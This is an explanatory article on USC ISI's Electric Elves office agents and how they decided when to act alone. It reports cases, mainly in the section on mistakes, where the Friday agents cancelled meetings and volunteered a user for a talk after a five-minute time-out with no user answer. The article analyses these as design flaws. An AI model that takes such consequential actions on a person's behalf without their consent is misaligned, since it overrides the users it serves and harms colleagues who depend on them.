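# The Electric Elves office assistants at USC's Information Sciences Institute: their mistakes and their redesign

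## What were the Electric Elves, and what did they do?

Electric Elves, or E-Elves, was a team of software agents that researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) built in 2000 to help run their own office. Here, an agent is a program that monitors some part of the world and acts on a person's behalf without waiting for a command each time. Every member of the research group had a personal agent, named Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant. It tracked its user's location, moved meetings when the user was running late, answered invitations to present at the group's research meeting, and helped order lunch.

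Hans Chalupsky, Yolanda Gil, Craig Knoblock, Kristina Lerman, Jean Oh, David Pynadath, Thomas Russ and Milind Tambe described the system in *Electric Elves* (2002), published in *AI Magazine*. To their knowledge, no earlier agent system had done routine work inside a human organisation. Paul Scerri, also at ISI, worked with Pynadath and Tambe on when an agent should act alone and when it should ask, a question they discussed at length in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002).

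The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research of interest to the US military, paid for the Elves through its Control of Agent-Based Systems programme, and the Air Force added support. The Information Sciences Institute's home page for the project, *Electric Elves*, lists three existing efforts that the project brought together. Tambe and Pynadath studied how agents work as a team. Knoblock, Lerman and Oh worked on getting reliable data from websites. Gil, Chalupsky and Russ worked on matching people and programs to tasks.

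Handling lunch and late meetings was a test case for military and disaster-response work. In a short symposium paper, *Electric Elves*, Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues (2000) imagined organisations in which every person has an agent. In a crisis, the agents would volunteer their people for a team, check that the team had the skills and equipment it needed, and follow its progress. *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* (2001), a news item from USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, reported that DARPA was interested in tracking individual soldiers and sailors during manoeuvres with thousands of troops. A research group's office offered the same kind of problem on a small scale, and the people there had agreed to accept the results.

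Members of the project recalled in a 2008 retrospective, *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why*, that they had originally set out to study coordination among the agents themselves. They listed the question of how much an agent should decide alone among the issues they had not anticipated. After a few weeks of use, Pynadath and colleagues were calling this question surprisingly important, because a small error by an agent could matter a great deal to the person it represented.

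### From a two-week trial to daily use

The earliest account of the agents at work is the paper *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 28 March 2000). By then the group had run a two-week trial on real meeting schedules. The five participants had two Palm handheld organisers and one GPS receiver between them. The researchers then extended the system to about ten members of the group.

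The agents ran continuously from 1 June 2000, except during stoppages for bug fixes and improvements. According to Scerri and colleagues, ten people used them heavily for seven months, until December 2000, with five to ten Fridays usually active at once and an occasional temporary one for a guest. (Other accounts put the number of users at nine, or the number of assistants at almost a dozen.) The user base then shrank a good deal because students graduated and staff moved away, but the system kept running. In April 2001 Tambe told USC Viterbi that the Elves could handle the professional lives of a nine-person group and that he expected similar products on the market soon.

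### Three terms

Much of what follows turns on who makes a decision, and the researchers had settled words for this.

*Adjustable autonomy* means that an agent varies, case by case, how much it decides alone and how much it leaves to others. An agent with fixed autonomy would either always act on its own or always ask. Friday was supposed to bother its user as little as possible with trivial questions, but consult the user before making a serious commitment on their behalf.

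A *transfer of control* hands over or takes back the right to make one particular decision. When Friday messages its user to ask what to do about a meeting, it transfers control of that decision to the user. The user might not reply, and if the message is an email, Friday may have no way to tell whether the user has read it. A user who hasn't read it has control of the decision without knowing it.

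*Miscoordination* occurs when members of a team take actions that don't fit together. In the Elves' work, the standard case was a group of people waiting in a meeting room for someone who was not coming.

### A late arrival from start to finish

In the spring of 2001, USC Viterbi reported that Tambe had gone to the airport to pick up a visitor and got held up in traffic, so he could not have reached a meeting on time. His agent detected the delay from his GPS position and signalled the other agents, and the meeting moved to a later time without Tambe doing anything.

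The agents could find out about meetings by reading the group's scheduling software. Once a meeting was on people's calendars, the system treated it as a joint commitment of everyone invited and assigned each user's Friday agent to monitor whether that user would attend.

Friday then had to determine where its user was, and Chalupsky and colleagues list four sources of information. The calendar showed where the user ought to be. Outside the building, a GPS receiver attached to a Palm VII, an organiser with a wireless connection, gave the user's actual position. Inside, infrared signals gave the position, and activity on the user's computer was a good sign that the user was at the desk. These sources gave only indirect evidence of the user's intentions. A person two corridors away five minutes before a meeting might be on the way or might have forgotten it.

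When the evidence suggested that the user was missing a meeting or was too far away to reach it in time, Friday sent a message to the user's Palm VII or mobile phone, or displayed a dialog box if the user was at a workstation. The user could cancel the meeting, delay it, or let it go ahead without him or her. If the user answered, Friday passed the decision to the other participants' Fridays, which notified their own users. If the user didn't answer, Friday had to decide whether to delay the meeting by one of several intervals, cancel it, or announce that its user would or would not be there.

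In the early trial, people found it easier to have Friday request a delay than to write to everybody, and Friday correctly postponed meetings for users who were stuck on the road and could not respond. Friday also affected punctuality. Members of the group used to dismiss ordinary calendar reminders and turn up late, but when Friday's dialog box appeared, they mostly had it tell their colleagues that they were attending, and then felt obliged to be on time.

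### Choosing a presenter

The group held regular research meetings at which someone had to present. Previously, emails circulated until somebody agreed to do it. The Elves replaced this with an auction, which opened automatically whenever the system received notice of a meeting that needed a presentation.

A bid consisted of two values, one for whether the person was capable of giving the presentation and one for whether he or she was willing. Each value was 1 for yes or 0 for no, so the best possible bid was (1,1). The first value came from a matchmaker, a program that held descriptions of what each group member could do. Friday could submit the bid on its user's behalf. In one auction that Scerri and colleagues use as an example, the Friday of a group member named Jay Modi bid that he was capable but unwilling, and the presentation went to Scerri, whose agent had made the highest bid.

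The difficult part of running an auction was deciding when to stop collecting bids. Users took about two days on average to decide whether they wanted to present, and some never bid. An auctioneer agent that waited longer might receive a better bid, but each day of waiting gave the presenter one less day to prepare. The agent could close the auction and name the winner itself, or leave the choice to the human team leader, who might have preferences that the bids didn't reflect. For example, bids that were each sensible could give the same willing person the job week after week. Users could also watch an auction in progress on a monitoring screen and intervene.

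USC Viterbi reported that the Elves also took into account who had gone longest without presenting. The bids described in the technical papers cover only capability and willingness, so USC Viterbi may have been loosely describing what the team leader contributed, or a refinement that the researchers did not write up.

### Lunch, visitors and conferences

For lunch meetings, the agents picked a nearby restaurant, chose dishes that other people had rated highly, and faxed the order to the restaurant with delivery instructions. They also ordered food for people working late. The group came to depend on this so much that the owner of a local Subway remarked that "more and more computers are getting to order food" and that he might have to start marketing to them.

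Accounts differ on how much the agents decided about lunch on their own, so this is less clear than the anecdote suggests. Chalupsky and colleagues list ordering meals among the decisions that the system still performed "without any autonomy", along with accepting meeting invitations and selecting restaurants. Scerri and colleagues count it among the four decisions to which they applied reasoning about autonomy, along with whether a user would make a meeting on time, whether to close an auction, and whether a user was willing to take on an open role. They add that the lunch decision was implemented more simply than the others.

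The two statements probably conflict less than they seem to. The *AI Magazine* article describes an agent as acting without autonomy when it asks its user what to do, and the journal paper illustrates lunch ordering with a screen on which Friday lets the user decide whether to order. On that reading, Friday asked, the user chose, and the software then did all the work of placing the order. The system may also have changed between the writing of the two papers. Either way, lunch orders are weak evidence of how well the agents judged when to act alone. The meeting decisions, which were harder and came up far more often, are much better evidence.

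When a visitor was coming, the agents also tracked the flight, notified people when it landed, and delayed the day's meetings if it was late. If the visitor arrived the evening before, the agents sent a welcome fax to the hotel with a list of well-reviewed restaurants nearby. Chalupsky and colleagues give flight tracking as an example of a job that suits software but would be unreasonable to ask of a secretary, since it means checking on a plane every few minutes.

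The researchers also tried using the system outside the institute to arrange informal meals at conferences. An agent looked up who was attending, estimated their research interests from their publications, and suggested people to invite. Guests with their own Elf received the invitation through it, and everyone else got a fax or an email. The agent then checked known dietary restrictions, found recommended restaurants nearby, and booked the one its user picked.

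### The rest of the machinery

A good deal of other software supported the Fridays. One matchmaker, PHOSPHORUS, took a description of a task, such as setting up a projector in a meeting room, and returned the people or programs able to do it. When nobody could do the whole task, it looked for a set of people who could do it together. A second, the Interest Matcher, found people with shared research interests, which it could infer from the abstracts of their papers. Outside information came through wrappers, programs that let an agent query a web page as though it were a database. A component called Ariadne learned to build wrappers from pages that a person had labelled, checked that the extracted data still looked right, and could often repair a wrapper after a website changed its layout. Teamcore connected all of these. It gave every agent a companion program, a Teamcore proxy, which recorded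 the agent's teams and its commitments to them. The proxies used STEAM, a general model of teamwork from Tambe's earlier paper *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, in which members jointly take up a goal, monitor whether the necessary roles are still filled, and make repairs when one is not. Programmers therefore didn't have to write separate rules of cooperation for each new task. A Teamcore proxy considered only the team, so Pynadath and colleagues added Friday to take account of the individual's preferences as well.

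### Why a team makes the choice harder

An assistant whose work affects only its user must decide when to ask him for a decision. He will usually decide better than the assistant, since he knows his own plans, but every question interrupts him. Scerri and colleagues say that most earlier research had treated the problem in this form. Some systems asked when the expected benefit of asking was greater than that of acting. Others asked whenever they were uncertain, or whenever a mistake could do serious harm. They then waited for an answer, and a long delay largely affected only the user.

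The plans of the user's coworkers depended on the answer, and Scerri and colleagues build this into their definition of the problem, which has six parts, ⟨A, α, ρ, ≍, d, E⟩. An agent A has a role ρ in a joint activity α. The coordination constraints ≍ are the ways in which that role has to fit with everyone else's. Someone must make a decision d, and E is the set of those who can make it. For a late arrival, A is Friday and α is the meeting. Friday's role is to see that its user arrives at the scheduled time, and the constraint is that all the participants arrive together. The decision is whether the user will attend at that time, and E contains only the user and Friday. The agent should choose the actions with the highest expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) *for the team*.

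An agent could be faithful to its own user, never making a decision he would have wanted to make himself, and still be a bad member of the team because it kept everyone else waiting. Trouble can also arise when each agent has served its user well. In the Barcelona paper, Scerri and colleagues imagine two junior researchers whose agents volunteer them for the two open places in a demonstration. Both were right to volunteer, but a head of department may want somebody more senior to go, and would then overrule the team's decision without faulting either individual decision.

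Suppose a user is in a car, the meeting starts in ten minutes, and Friday has sent its question. Users replied to a dialog box on their workstations in about five minutes on average, but took about an hour to reply to a question sent to a Palm organiser. Friday cannot distinguish a user who is about to reply from one who has not seen the message. If it keeps waiting, the others will gather in the room not knowing whether to begin. If it announces that the user is not coming, he may arrive two minutes later and find that the meeting has gone ahead without him or that people have left. It can delay the meeting by 15 minutes in case he replies in the meantime, but that disrupts the schedule of everyone invited, including those who were on time.

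## How did the first version decide when to act alone?

The researchers expected people to differ in how much they would let an agent decide, and they didn't want to set up each Friday agent by hand. In *Adaptive Agent Integration Architectures for Heterogeneous Team Members*, Tambe, Pynadath and colleagues give the example of an agent that commits its user to replace a missing discussion leader because the user knows the topic well. Some people would want their agent to do this without asking and others would not, and their preferences might change from one meeting to the next. Each agent therefore had to learn its own user's preferences.

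The group took its method from CAP, a program that advised its user on scheduling meetings. *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) had described CAP six years earlier, and Scerri and colleagues call it a success. Like CAP, Friday recorded its user's choices and learned to predict the next one. CAP's user could ignore its advice, but Friday could act on its own predictions. If it predicted that its user would cancel a meeting, it could cancel the meeting itself, and everyone invited would hear about it.

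### Two decision trees

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a final result. Friday built two of these trees from past cases using C4.5, a standard program that Ross Quinlan published in 1993. The action tree predicted what the user would want done about a meeting, such as delaying it by five minutes, cancelling it, or announcing whether he would attend. The permission tree predicted whether he would want Friday to do this without asking him. If the permission tree predicted that he would, Friday carried out the action tree's result. Otherwise, it asked the user.

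The examples came from a dialog box on the user's screen. It showed the reason the meeting needed attention, followed by the available options and a check-box where the user could indicate whether Friday should ask for confirmation in similar situations. Each completed dialog box therefore supplied one example for each tree.

Friday stored the answers together with about a dozen attributes of the situation. Some described the user, such as his seniority and the location of his office. Others described the meeting: its time and place, the resources reserved for it, the number of attendees, and the most important attendee. Friday took these from calendars and organisational charts and added the user's current whereabouts. In the version that Scerri and colleagues described in March 2000, the action tree used eleven attributes and the permission tree used twelve. The twelfth was probably the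 agent's own predicted action, which Scerri and colleagues list among the attributes. Including it would have made sense, because a user might let Friday delay a meeting by five minutes without asking but want to hear about a cancellation first.

The designers did use facts about the other participants, and Tambe and colleagues say this set their method apart from earlier work on adapting an agent's autonomy. But the designers used those facts only to predict what the user would say. Neither tree included an estimate of how much a decision, or the lack of one, would harm the other people in the meeting.

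Pynadath and colleagues distinguish a training mode, in which the user gave Friday this feedback, from actual use, in which Friday applied what it had learned. In practice the two overlapped during the first trial, because C4.5 kept learning from each new case and Friday used the revised trees for the next prediction.

### How a few cases can produce too broad a rule

C4.5 starts with all the past cases in one group and looks for the attribute that best sorts them by outcome. It measures how mixed a group is by its entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of cases with outcome i. Entropy is 0 when every case in the group has the same outcome, and 1 when the cases are split evenly between two outcomes. The program calculates how much each possible split would reduce the entropy, and adjusts the result to avoid favoring attributes that divide the cases into many small groups. It makes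 the best split, then repeats the process within each new group until more splitting no longer helps.

The following example is invented. Suppose Friday has seen its user deal with six meetings that he could not reach on time.

| Case | People in the meeting | Where the user was | What he chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Outside the building | Cancel |
| 2 | 2 | Outside the building | Cancel |
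| 3 | 2 | In the building | Delay |
| 4 | 5 | In the building | Delay |
| 5 | 6 | In the building | Delay |
| 6 | 8 | In the building | Delay |

With two cancellations and four delays, the entropy of the whole group is about 0.92. Splitting the cases by the size of the meeting only halves it, to 0.46, because the three two-person meetings still include both outcomes. Splitting them by the user's location cuts it to zero. C4.5 therefore chooses location and stops there. The resulting tree cancels the meeting if the user is outside the building and delays it if he is inside.

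This rule fits all six cases. But suppose the two cancelled meetings were both informal chats with the same student, on days when the user was at home with a cold. A month later, he is stuck in traffic on his way to a meeting of eight people and wants it delayed, but the tree gives "cancel". None of the six cases combined a large meeting with an absent user, so C4.5 had no evidence against the rule. If the user had also let Friday handle the two chats without confirmation, but not the other four meetings, the permission tree would generalize in the same way, and Friday would cancel the large meeting without asking.

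Machine-learning researchers call this over-generalisation and usually correct it with more examples, but Friday had very few. Even if each of the eleven attributes could take only two values, there would be 2,048 combinations, so 20 past meetings would cover less than 1 per cent of them.

C4.5 also weighted all mistakes equally, so a needless five-minute delay and a needless cancellation each counted as one wrong prediction. After the first few weeks of use, Pynadath and colleagues reported that agents had cancelled a meeting in one or two instances when the user would have preferred something else. They suggested this equal weighting as a possible reason.

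### The trial of March 2000

Scerri and colleagues report results for two of the five participants in the two-week trial, both among the more experienced users. There are 20 data points for User 1 and 10 for User 2.

User 1's agent made some errors at first in predicting which option its user would pick, but it made none after ten meetings. User 1 gave it full autonomy. User 2's agent continued to make errors, and User 2 gave it no autonomy. Scerri and colleagues attribute the continued errors to User 2's tendency to choose something different for each meeting, such as a five-minute delay, a cancellation, or an announcement of attendance or absence. They thought User 1 was satisfied with the agent's learning and User 2 was suspicious of its predictions.

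The trial showed that the method could run on real calendars, and that ten meetings were enough to produce useful predictions for at least one person. It also gave some support to the idea that an agent should act alone only after its predictions have proved accurate, since the user who let the agent do so was the one whose agent was accurate.

With only one person on each side of the comparison, though, the data can't separate the explanation that Scerri and colleagues prefer from two others. User 2's agent may have been at an earlier stage, since it only ever had ten meetings, and User 1's agent needed that many to stop making errors. User 2 may also have had consistent reasons for each choice that none of the eleven attributes captured.

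The trial also could not show that an agent was safe to leave alone. User 1's agent got about ten meetings in a row right. If each meeting carried the same independent chance of an error, ten straight successes would still be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with an error rate as high as 26 per cent. A mistake that occurred once in fifty meetings would probably not have appeared in so few meetings, but it would appear before long with ten agents running all day.

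User 1 allowed everything and User 2 allowed nothing, so the permission tree also couldn't learn from either of them when to act alone and when to ask.

Tambe and colleagues tested that part of the design with more data. They made five random splits of 58 real meetings from users' scheduling programs, each with 36 meetings for training and 22 for testing. Predictions about autonomy became more accurate with more training examples, usually reaching up to 91 per cent (20 of 22 correct), but using more than 36 examples brought no further improvement. Meetings of "middle importance" were especially difficult to predict, and people's answers about autonomy for these sometimes appeared inconsistent. Tambe and colleagues could not tell whether people really were inconsistent or whether the attributes left out something that mattered to them.

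This is better evidence than the two-user comparison, and Scerri and colleagues' later description of the early tests as promising is fair. But the five splits reused the same 58 meetings, so they were not five independent tests. An accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish between an agent asking when it could have acted, which takes a few seconds of the user's time, and acting when it should have asked, which might cancel something important. Two errors in 22 could therefore be harmless or serious.

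### Waiting for an answer that didn't come

The first serious problem arose when the permission tree worked as intended. When it gave "ask", Friday sent its question and waited, and the design set no limit on how long. Chalupsky and colleagues explain that users would withhold permission for certain decisions and then sometimes be unavailable when those decisions came up. Meanwhile, the other participants wasted their time in the meeting room, waiting for word that never came from the missing person's Friday.

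The problem arose partly because the method was a decision tree, which takes a description of a situation and returns a label. One label was "ask the user," and once Friday had asked, the tree did not specify what to do next. The early tests were also poorly suited to revealing the problem, because C4.5 learned from users' answers and an unanswered question produced no example.

Friday's questions were bound to go unanswered often, because it mostly needed to ask about a meeting when its user was late or missing, and therefore often driving, talking to somebody, or away from his desk. The problem would have been worst for cautious users. An agent like User 2's would have asked every time, and each unanswered question would have inconvenienced its user's colleagues. User 1's kind of agent would never have had to wait, because it had permission to decide everything.

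### The five-minute time-out

The researchers added a time limit. Friday still asked the user first whenever the permission tree called for it, but if the user did not answer within five minutes, it carried out the action that the action tree had predicted. Scerri and colleagues later introduced a shorthand in which H means giving the decision to the human user and A means leaving it to the agent. In this notation, the time limit changed Friday's strategy when it asked from H to H(5)A, where 5 is the number of minutes the user had to answer.

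This approach was reasonable because it limited how long a roomful of people could be left waiting for an answer. The user still had the first chance to decide and lost it only by not responding. The approach also required almost no new machinery, since the action tree already produced a prediction for every case, and the prediction was usually right for a user with regular habits. A decent guess seemed better for everyone than no decision. Scerri and colleagues report that performance improved.

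The user's chance of replying before Friday acted alone depended on where he was, since the average reply took five minutes at a workstation but an hour on a Palm. An exponential distribution is a simple model of reply times, in which a reply is equally likely to come in the next minute however long the user has already been silent. Under this model, about 63 per cent of workstation replies would arrive within the five-minute limit, but only 8 per cent of Palm replies. Friday would therefore nearly always have decided before a user on the road replied.

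The time-out also overrode the permission tree where its result mattered most. Friday asked when the user had not wanted it to make such decisions alone, often because its predictions were poor, as with User 2. If the user didn't answer within five minutes, Friday acted on its prediction anyway. Wrongly delaying a meeting by a few minutes would do little harm, but the same five-minute limit applied to cancelling one. The group ran this version around the clock, and four serious errors followed.

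## What mistakes did the agents make, and why?

The agents cancelled two meetings that should have gone ahead, postponed another almost 50 times, and volunteered Milind Tambe for a talk he didn't want to give. Scerri and colleagues present these "dramatic failures" as examples, so there may have been others, and we can't tell from them how often the five-minute version went wrong.

The project's papers also describe mistakes that the researchers only imagined. Chalupsky and colleagues warn that an agent acting alone might order an expensive dinner for a user who isn't hungry, or volunteer a busy user for a presentation. Only the presentation mistake happened. The title *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* doesn't refer to a real mishap. Barcelona hosted the Agents 2000 conference, and Scerri and colleagues wrote the paper two months before the agents began running continuously.

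### The cancelled meeting with the director

Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled his meeting with the director of his division. Scerri and colleagues attribute this to over-generalisation, meaning that C4.5, the program that learned Friday's decision trees, had drawn too broad a rule from its examples. They mention a time-out for two of the other errors but not this one, so Friday probably cancelled without asking him. If so, the action tree wrongly predicted that Tambe would want to cancel, and the permission tree wrongly predicted that he wouldn't mind Friday doing so without checking.

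Friday recorded who the most important attendee was, so it probably had the information it needed. But its decision tree might have left out the other person's rank if location or meeting size was enough to separate Tambe's earlier cancellations from his delays, and few of those cases involved the director.

The mistake caused problems for Tambe and for the director, who had no say in how much Tambe let his agent decide. A cancellation is also hard to undo, because people make other plans once they hear about it.

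Scerri and colleagues conclude that the agent should have explicitly considered the harm that risky decisions could do. As an invented example, suppose that wrongly cancelling a meeting with the director is 50 times as bad as wrongly delaying it, and let *p* be the probability that Tambe really wants to cancel. Cancelling then has an expected harm of 50(1 − *p*), and delaying has an expected harm of *p*, so cancelling is better only if *p* is above 50/51, or about 98 per cent. C4.5 instead chose whichever outcome was most common among the matching past cases, even if the majority was small.

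The threshold also affects how many examples are enough. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a probability from a short unbroken run. After *n* cases with the same outcome, it puts the chance of that outcome in the next case at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If Tambe had cancelled three similar meetings out of three, the estimate would be 80 per cent, far too low to justify the risk. Friday would have needed about 50 cancellations in a row. Three examples might be enough for a five-minute delay, where a mistake does little harm.

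The cancellations of this meeting and the next one may be the "one or two" wrong cancellations that Pynadath and colleagues had mentioned. They had tentatively blamed those on C4.5's equal weighting of all mistakes, a problem they made their top priority.

### The cancelled research meeting

David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting. This time the permission tree worked correctly, and Friday gave Pynadath the chance to decide. He didn't reply within five minutes, so Friday acted on the action tree's prediction, which was wrong.

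The cancellation affected the whole group, including anyone who had prepared a talk for that week. One person's absence is rarely a good reason to cancel a meeting of about ten people, and Friday could have taken the much milder step of announcing that Pynadath would not be there. But an agent could cancel a group meeting as well as a chat between two people, and nothing in its reasoning made it less likely to cancel the group meeting.

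The time-out made this kind of error likely whenever the action tree was wrong, because users often took much longer than five minutes to reply. Scerri and colleagues used an exponential model in their calculations, which assumes that a user who hasn't replied yet is equally likely to reply at any moment. The chance that a user still hasn't replied after *t* minutes is then e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average reply time in minutes. The percentages and waiting times below come from putting the researchers' averages into this formula, and were not published by the researchers themselves.

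| How Friday asked, or what it asked | Average time to reply | Chance of no reply within 5 minutes | Wait needed for a 90% chance of a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialog box on a workstation | 5 minutes | 37% | 12 minutes |
| Message to a Palm | 1 hour | 92% | 2 hours 18 minutes |
| Request to give a presentation | 2 days | 99.8% | 4.6 days |

Changing the limit would not have solved the problem. If Friday had waited long enough to get most of the Palm replies, the other participants might have sat in the meeting room for over two hours.

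The Palm figure depends heavily on the assumption about how replies are spread out. If nine users in ten replied after two minutes and the tenth after almost ten hours, the average would still be an hour, but 90 per cent of replies would arrive within the limit. Real replies probably fell between these patterns, since some people would have had the Palm in their hand and others would have left it in a bag. The assumption matters less for the request to present, because few people decide within five minutes whether to prepare a talk.

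The harm from the time-out also depended on how Friday's decision compared with the user's. Scerri and colleagues estimate that the user's decision was sometimes about as good as Friday's and sometimes about ten times as good. In their model, the five-minute time-out works well in the first case and very badly in the second.

A simplified calculation that ignores the harm done by waiting shows why. If the user's decision is worth 10 and Friday's is worth 1, asking at a workstation with a five-minute limit gives an average of 0.63 × 10 + 0.37 × 1, or about 6.7. By Palm, the average is 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × 1, or about 1.7, which is not much better than letting Friday decide without asking. If both decisions are worth 10, the average is 10 wherever the user is, and the time-out does no harm.

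Scerri and colleagues say that Friday should have delayed the meeting to give Pynadath more time to respond. An extra 15 minutes would have raised the chance of a reply from 63 to 98 per cent at a workstation and from 8 to 28 per cent by Palm. Pynadath might also have turned up in the meantime, and starting a meeting 15 minutes late does much less damage than not holding it.

### The meeting delayed almost 50 times

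Another Friday agent delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. Scerri and colleagues say that the agent was correctly applying a rule it had learned. Its user had presumably asked for five-minute delays when running late, and a single delay of that kind is considerate.

Friday kept delaying meetings because it handled each decision separately. A delay gave the meeting a new start time. If the user was still missing at that time, Friday treated the situation as a new case, and the decision tree produced the same result. The attributes the researchers describe include the meeting's time, location and number of attendees, but not the number of times Friday had already delayed it. Without that number, Friday would have had little basis for distinguishing the last delay from the first.

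More accurate predictions would not necessarily have helped. The trial in March 2000 counted an error whenever the agent failed to predict its user's choice. If this user really would have chosen another five minutes each time, Friday would have scored almost 50 correct predictions in a row.

The changes mostly inconvenienced the other participants. Their own Fridays notified them of each change, so a meeting with four other people would have produced nearly 200 notices. They would also have struggled to get anything else done, since the meeting was always about to start.

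Friday's reasoning did not account for this annoyance. In their later work, Scerri and colleagues point out that delaying a meeting for the third time is much worse than delaying it once, because each delay annoys the participants more than the last. If Friday had included a penalty that grew with each delay, it would eventually have stopped delaying the meeting, even if it considered only its next action. But it might have made five or six short delays first. To choose one longer delay at the start, it would have had to compare whole sequences of actions. Scerri and colleagues attribute the error to this failure to plan ahead.

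Friday also didn't infer anything from its user's continued absence. Suppose, in another invented example, that there is an 80 per cent chance that a missing user is on his way and a 20 per cent chance that he isn't coming. If he is on his way, he has an even chance of arriving in each five-minute period. After three delays without his arrival, the chance that he is still on his way has fallen to 33 per cent. After ten, it is below half of one per cent. An agent that reasoned like this would have told everyone that its user wasn't coming, and the others could have started without him or gone back to work.

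### The talk Tambe didn't want to give

Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give. Chalupsky and colleagues explain that C4.5 had created an incorrect rule from a few examples. Friday tried to ask Tambe first, but when five minutes passed without an answer, it followed the rule.

The five-minute time-out made even less sense for talks than for meetings, because nobody was sitting in a room waiting for Tambe's answer. Users took two days on average to decide about a talk, and five minutes is less than 0.2 per cent of that. Friday could have waited until shortly before the auction closed with very little inconvenience to anyone.

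Most of the burden fell on Tambe, who would have had to prepare the talk or get out of it. If he withdrew after winning the auction, his replacement would have less time to prepare. A false bid could also displace a speaker who wanted to present, because the auction treated a bid that Friday made on its own the same as one from Tambe.

Scerri and colleagues suggest the same remedy for this error as for the cancelled research meeting: delay the meeting to give the user more time. That remedy fits less well here, because they also say, when discussing how long to keep an auction open, that the drawbacks of rescheduling a research meeting are too great for it to be useful. Friday only needed to hold back the bid. If it had to do something by default, not volunteering Tambe would have been safer, since the group could ask somebody else.

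### Which changes would have helped?

The errors had several causes, so fixing one cause would not have prevented them all. The table gives a rough judgement of what each change would have done on its own.

| Change | Meeting with the director | Research meeting | Almost 50 delays | Unwanted talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many more examples of the same kind | Probably prevented | Possibly prevented | No effect | Probably prevented |
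| Weighing how bad each error would be for the user | Probably prevented | Possibly prevented | Little effect | Probably prevented |
| Removing the time limit | No effect | Prevented | No effect | Prevented |
| Counting the cost to colleagues | Possibly prevented | Probably prevented | Stopped sooner | Little effect |
| Looking ahead | Little effect | Possibly prevented | Prevented only if delays also had a cost | Possibly prevented |

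Removing the time limit would certainly have prevented two errors, but Friday would have gone back to waiting indefinitely.

To stop the repeated delays, Friday needed both a penalty for bothering people and a way to add up that penalty over time. Looking ahead would not have been enough on its own. If one delay carries no penalty, 50 delays carry none either, so an agent that compares sequences of actions would not avoid them.

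Chalupsky and colleagues take the failures as evidence that methods designed for one agent and one user run into difficulty in a team. Their example is Tambe's unwanted talk, but an assistant that worked for only one person could also accept an invitation to speak because of a bad rule. The team contributed to that mistake indirectly, because the researchers had added the time-out to stop colleagues from waiting indefinitely. The cancelled research meeting and the repeated delays are better evidence, since in both, Friday's actions mainly affected people whose interests it had no way to consider.

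All of these explanations come from the people who built the system, in papers that go on to propose a replacement for it. Researchers in that position might blame the old method before considering a programming error or bad location data. Still, the explanations fit what the trees and the time-out were designed to do, and Tambe and Pynadath were well placed to know what had gone wrong because three of the four errors involved their own agents.

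### Would more data have been enough?

Scerri and colleagues concede that, in theory, C4.5 might eventually have learned rules that balanced the costs and handled all the special cases, but they say this would have required a very large amount of training data.

At User 1's rate of ten cases a week in the March trial, Friday would have needed almost four years to encounter each of the 2,048 combinations of two-valued attributes once, even if none repeated. A tree can be learned without all of them, because some attributes will turn out not to matter. But serious mistakes tend to involve unusual meetings, for which examples arrive most slowly. If Tambe met the director once a month, it would take more than four years to collect the 50 consistent examples in the calculation above, and Tambe's preferences could easily change in that time.

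The purpose of the learning was to fit each agent to its own user. Combining the examples from all ten users would have sped up data collection but worked against that purpose.

Some of the problems would have remained however much data the researchers collected. Each example recorded what one user wanted, so Friday could learn how its decisions affected colleagues only if its user had considered them when answering. It couldn't learn to stop after three delays unless the researchers gave it an attribute that counted them. The five-minute limit was not part of either tree, so more examples could make Friday's action after the time-out more accurate but could not teach it to wait longer for a Palm reply. The concession is reasonable for C4.5 in general, since someone could design better attributes and a wider choice of actions for it to learn from, but it overstates what the version the group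 was running could have learned.

Programmers can also modify a decision-tree learner to count some mistakes more heavily than others. This might have saved the meeting with the director without any extra data, but it would not have given Friday anything useful to do while waiting for an answer.

Scerri and colleagues allow that C4.5 may suit some agents that have to decide when to act alone. They say an agent needs different strategies only if conditions such as the chance of a reply or the harm done by waiting change significantly from one decision to the next. If those conditions stay much the same, a single strategy may always be appropriate, and C4.5 might learn it from a small amount of data.

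This would help explain why a similar method had worked for CAP, where a bad suggestion usually wasted only a moment of the user's time. Conditions in the Elves' office varied much more. Average reply times varied by a factor of almost 600, from five minutes to two days. Scerri and colleagues estimate that the disruption caused by rescheduling also varied by a factor of about ten, and they contrast a small informal meeting with a full lecture room at 5 p.m. on a Friday. In a group whose members stayed at their desks and mostly met in pairs, the five-minute version might have been good enough.

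## How does the redesigned reasoning choose between asking, waiting, acting and rescheduling?

Conditions in the office varied so much that no single rule for asking and acting could suit every decision, so the researchers had Friday choose among plans. For example, Friday might ask the user, wait five minutes, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, wait another 15 minutes for a reply, and then decide without him. Scerri and colleagues call such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy. Some of its actions give someone control of the decision, and others change the team's arrangements to allow more time for it. Friday carries out the actions in order until whoever has control makes the decision, and then skips the rest.

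Friday can hand over a decision more safely if it can also take it back. Otherwise, it must either risk a long wait for an answer or rely on its own poorer judgement.

### How to write a strategy down

The researchers write the old time-out as H(5)A, meaning that the human has five minutes to answer, and then the agent decides. Scerri and colleagues also use e for any person or agent who could make the decision. In the examples that follow, e is always the user, so the time-out is e(5)A, and the version before it, which had no time limit, is e.

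The new letter is D, for a coordination change, such as delaying a meeting by 15 minutes. The delay doesn't settle whether the user will attend, but it makes the question less urgent. In the strategy eDeA, Friday asks the user, delays the meeting if there is no answer, keeps waiting for one, and finally decides by itself.

Letters can repeat, as in Scerri and colleagues' example ADAH. The agent tries to decide alone, but its computer is busy with more important work. It delays the activity, tries again, and gives the human the decision if it still has no result. Even with one user, one agent and one kind of delay, there are 6,560 sequences of up to eight steps that begin by giving the user or the agent control, and each can have many time limits. Most are pointless for Friday because it can usually decide at once, so nothing after the first A matters.

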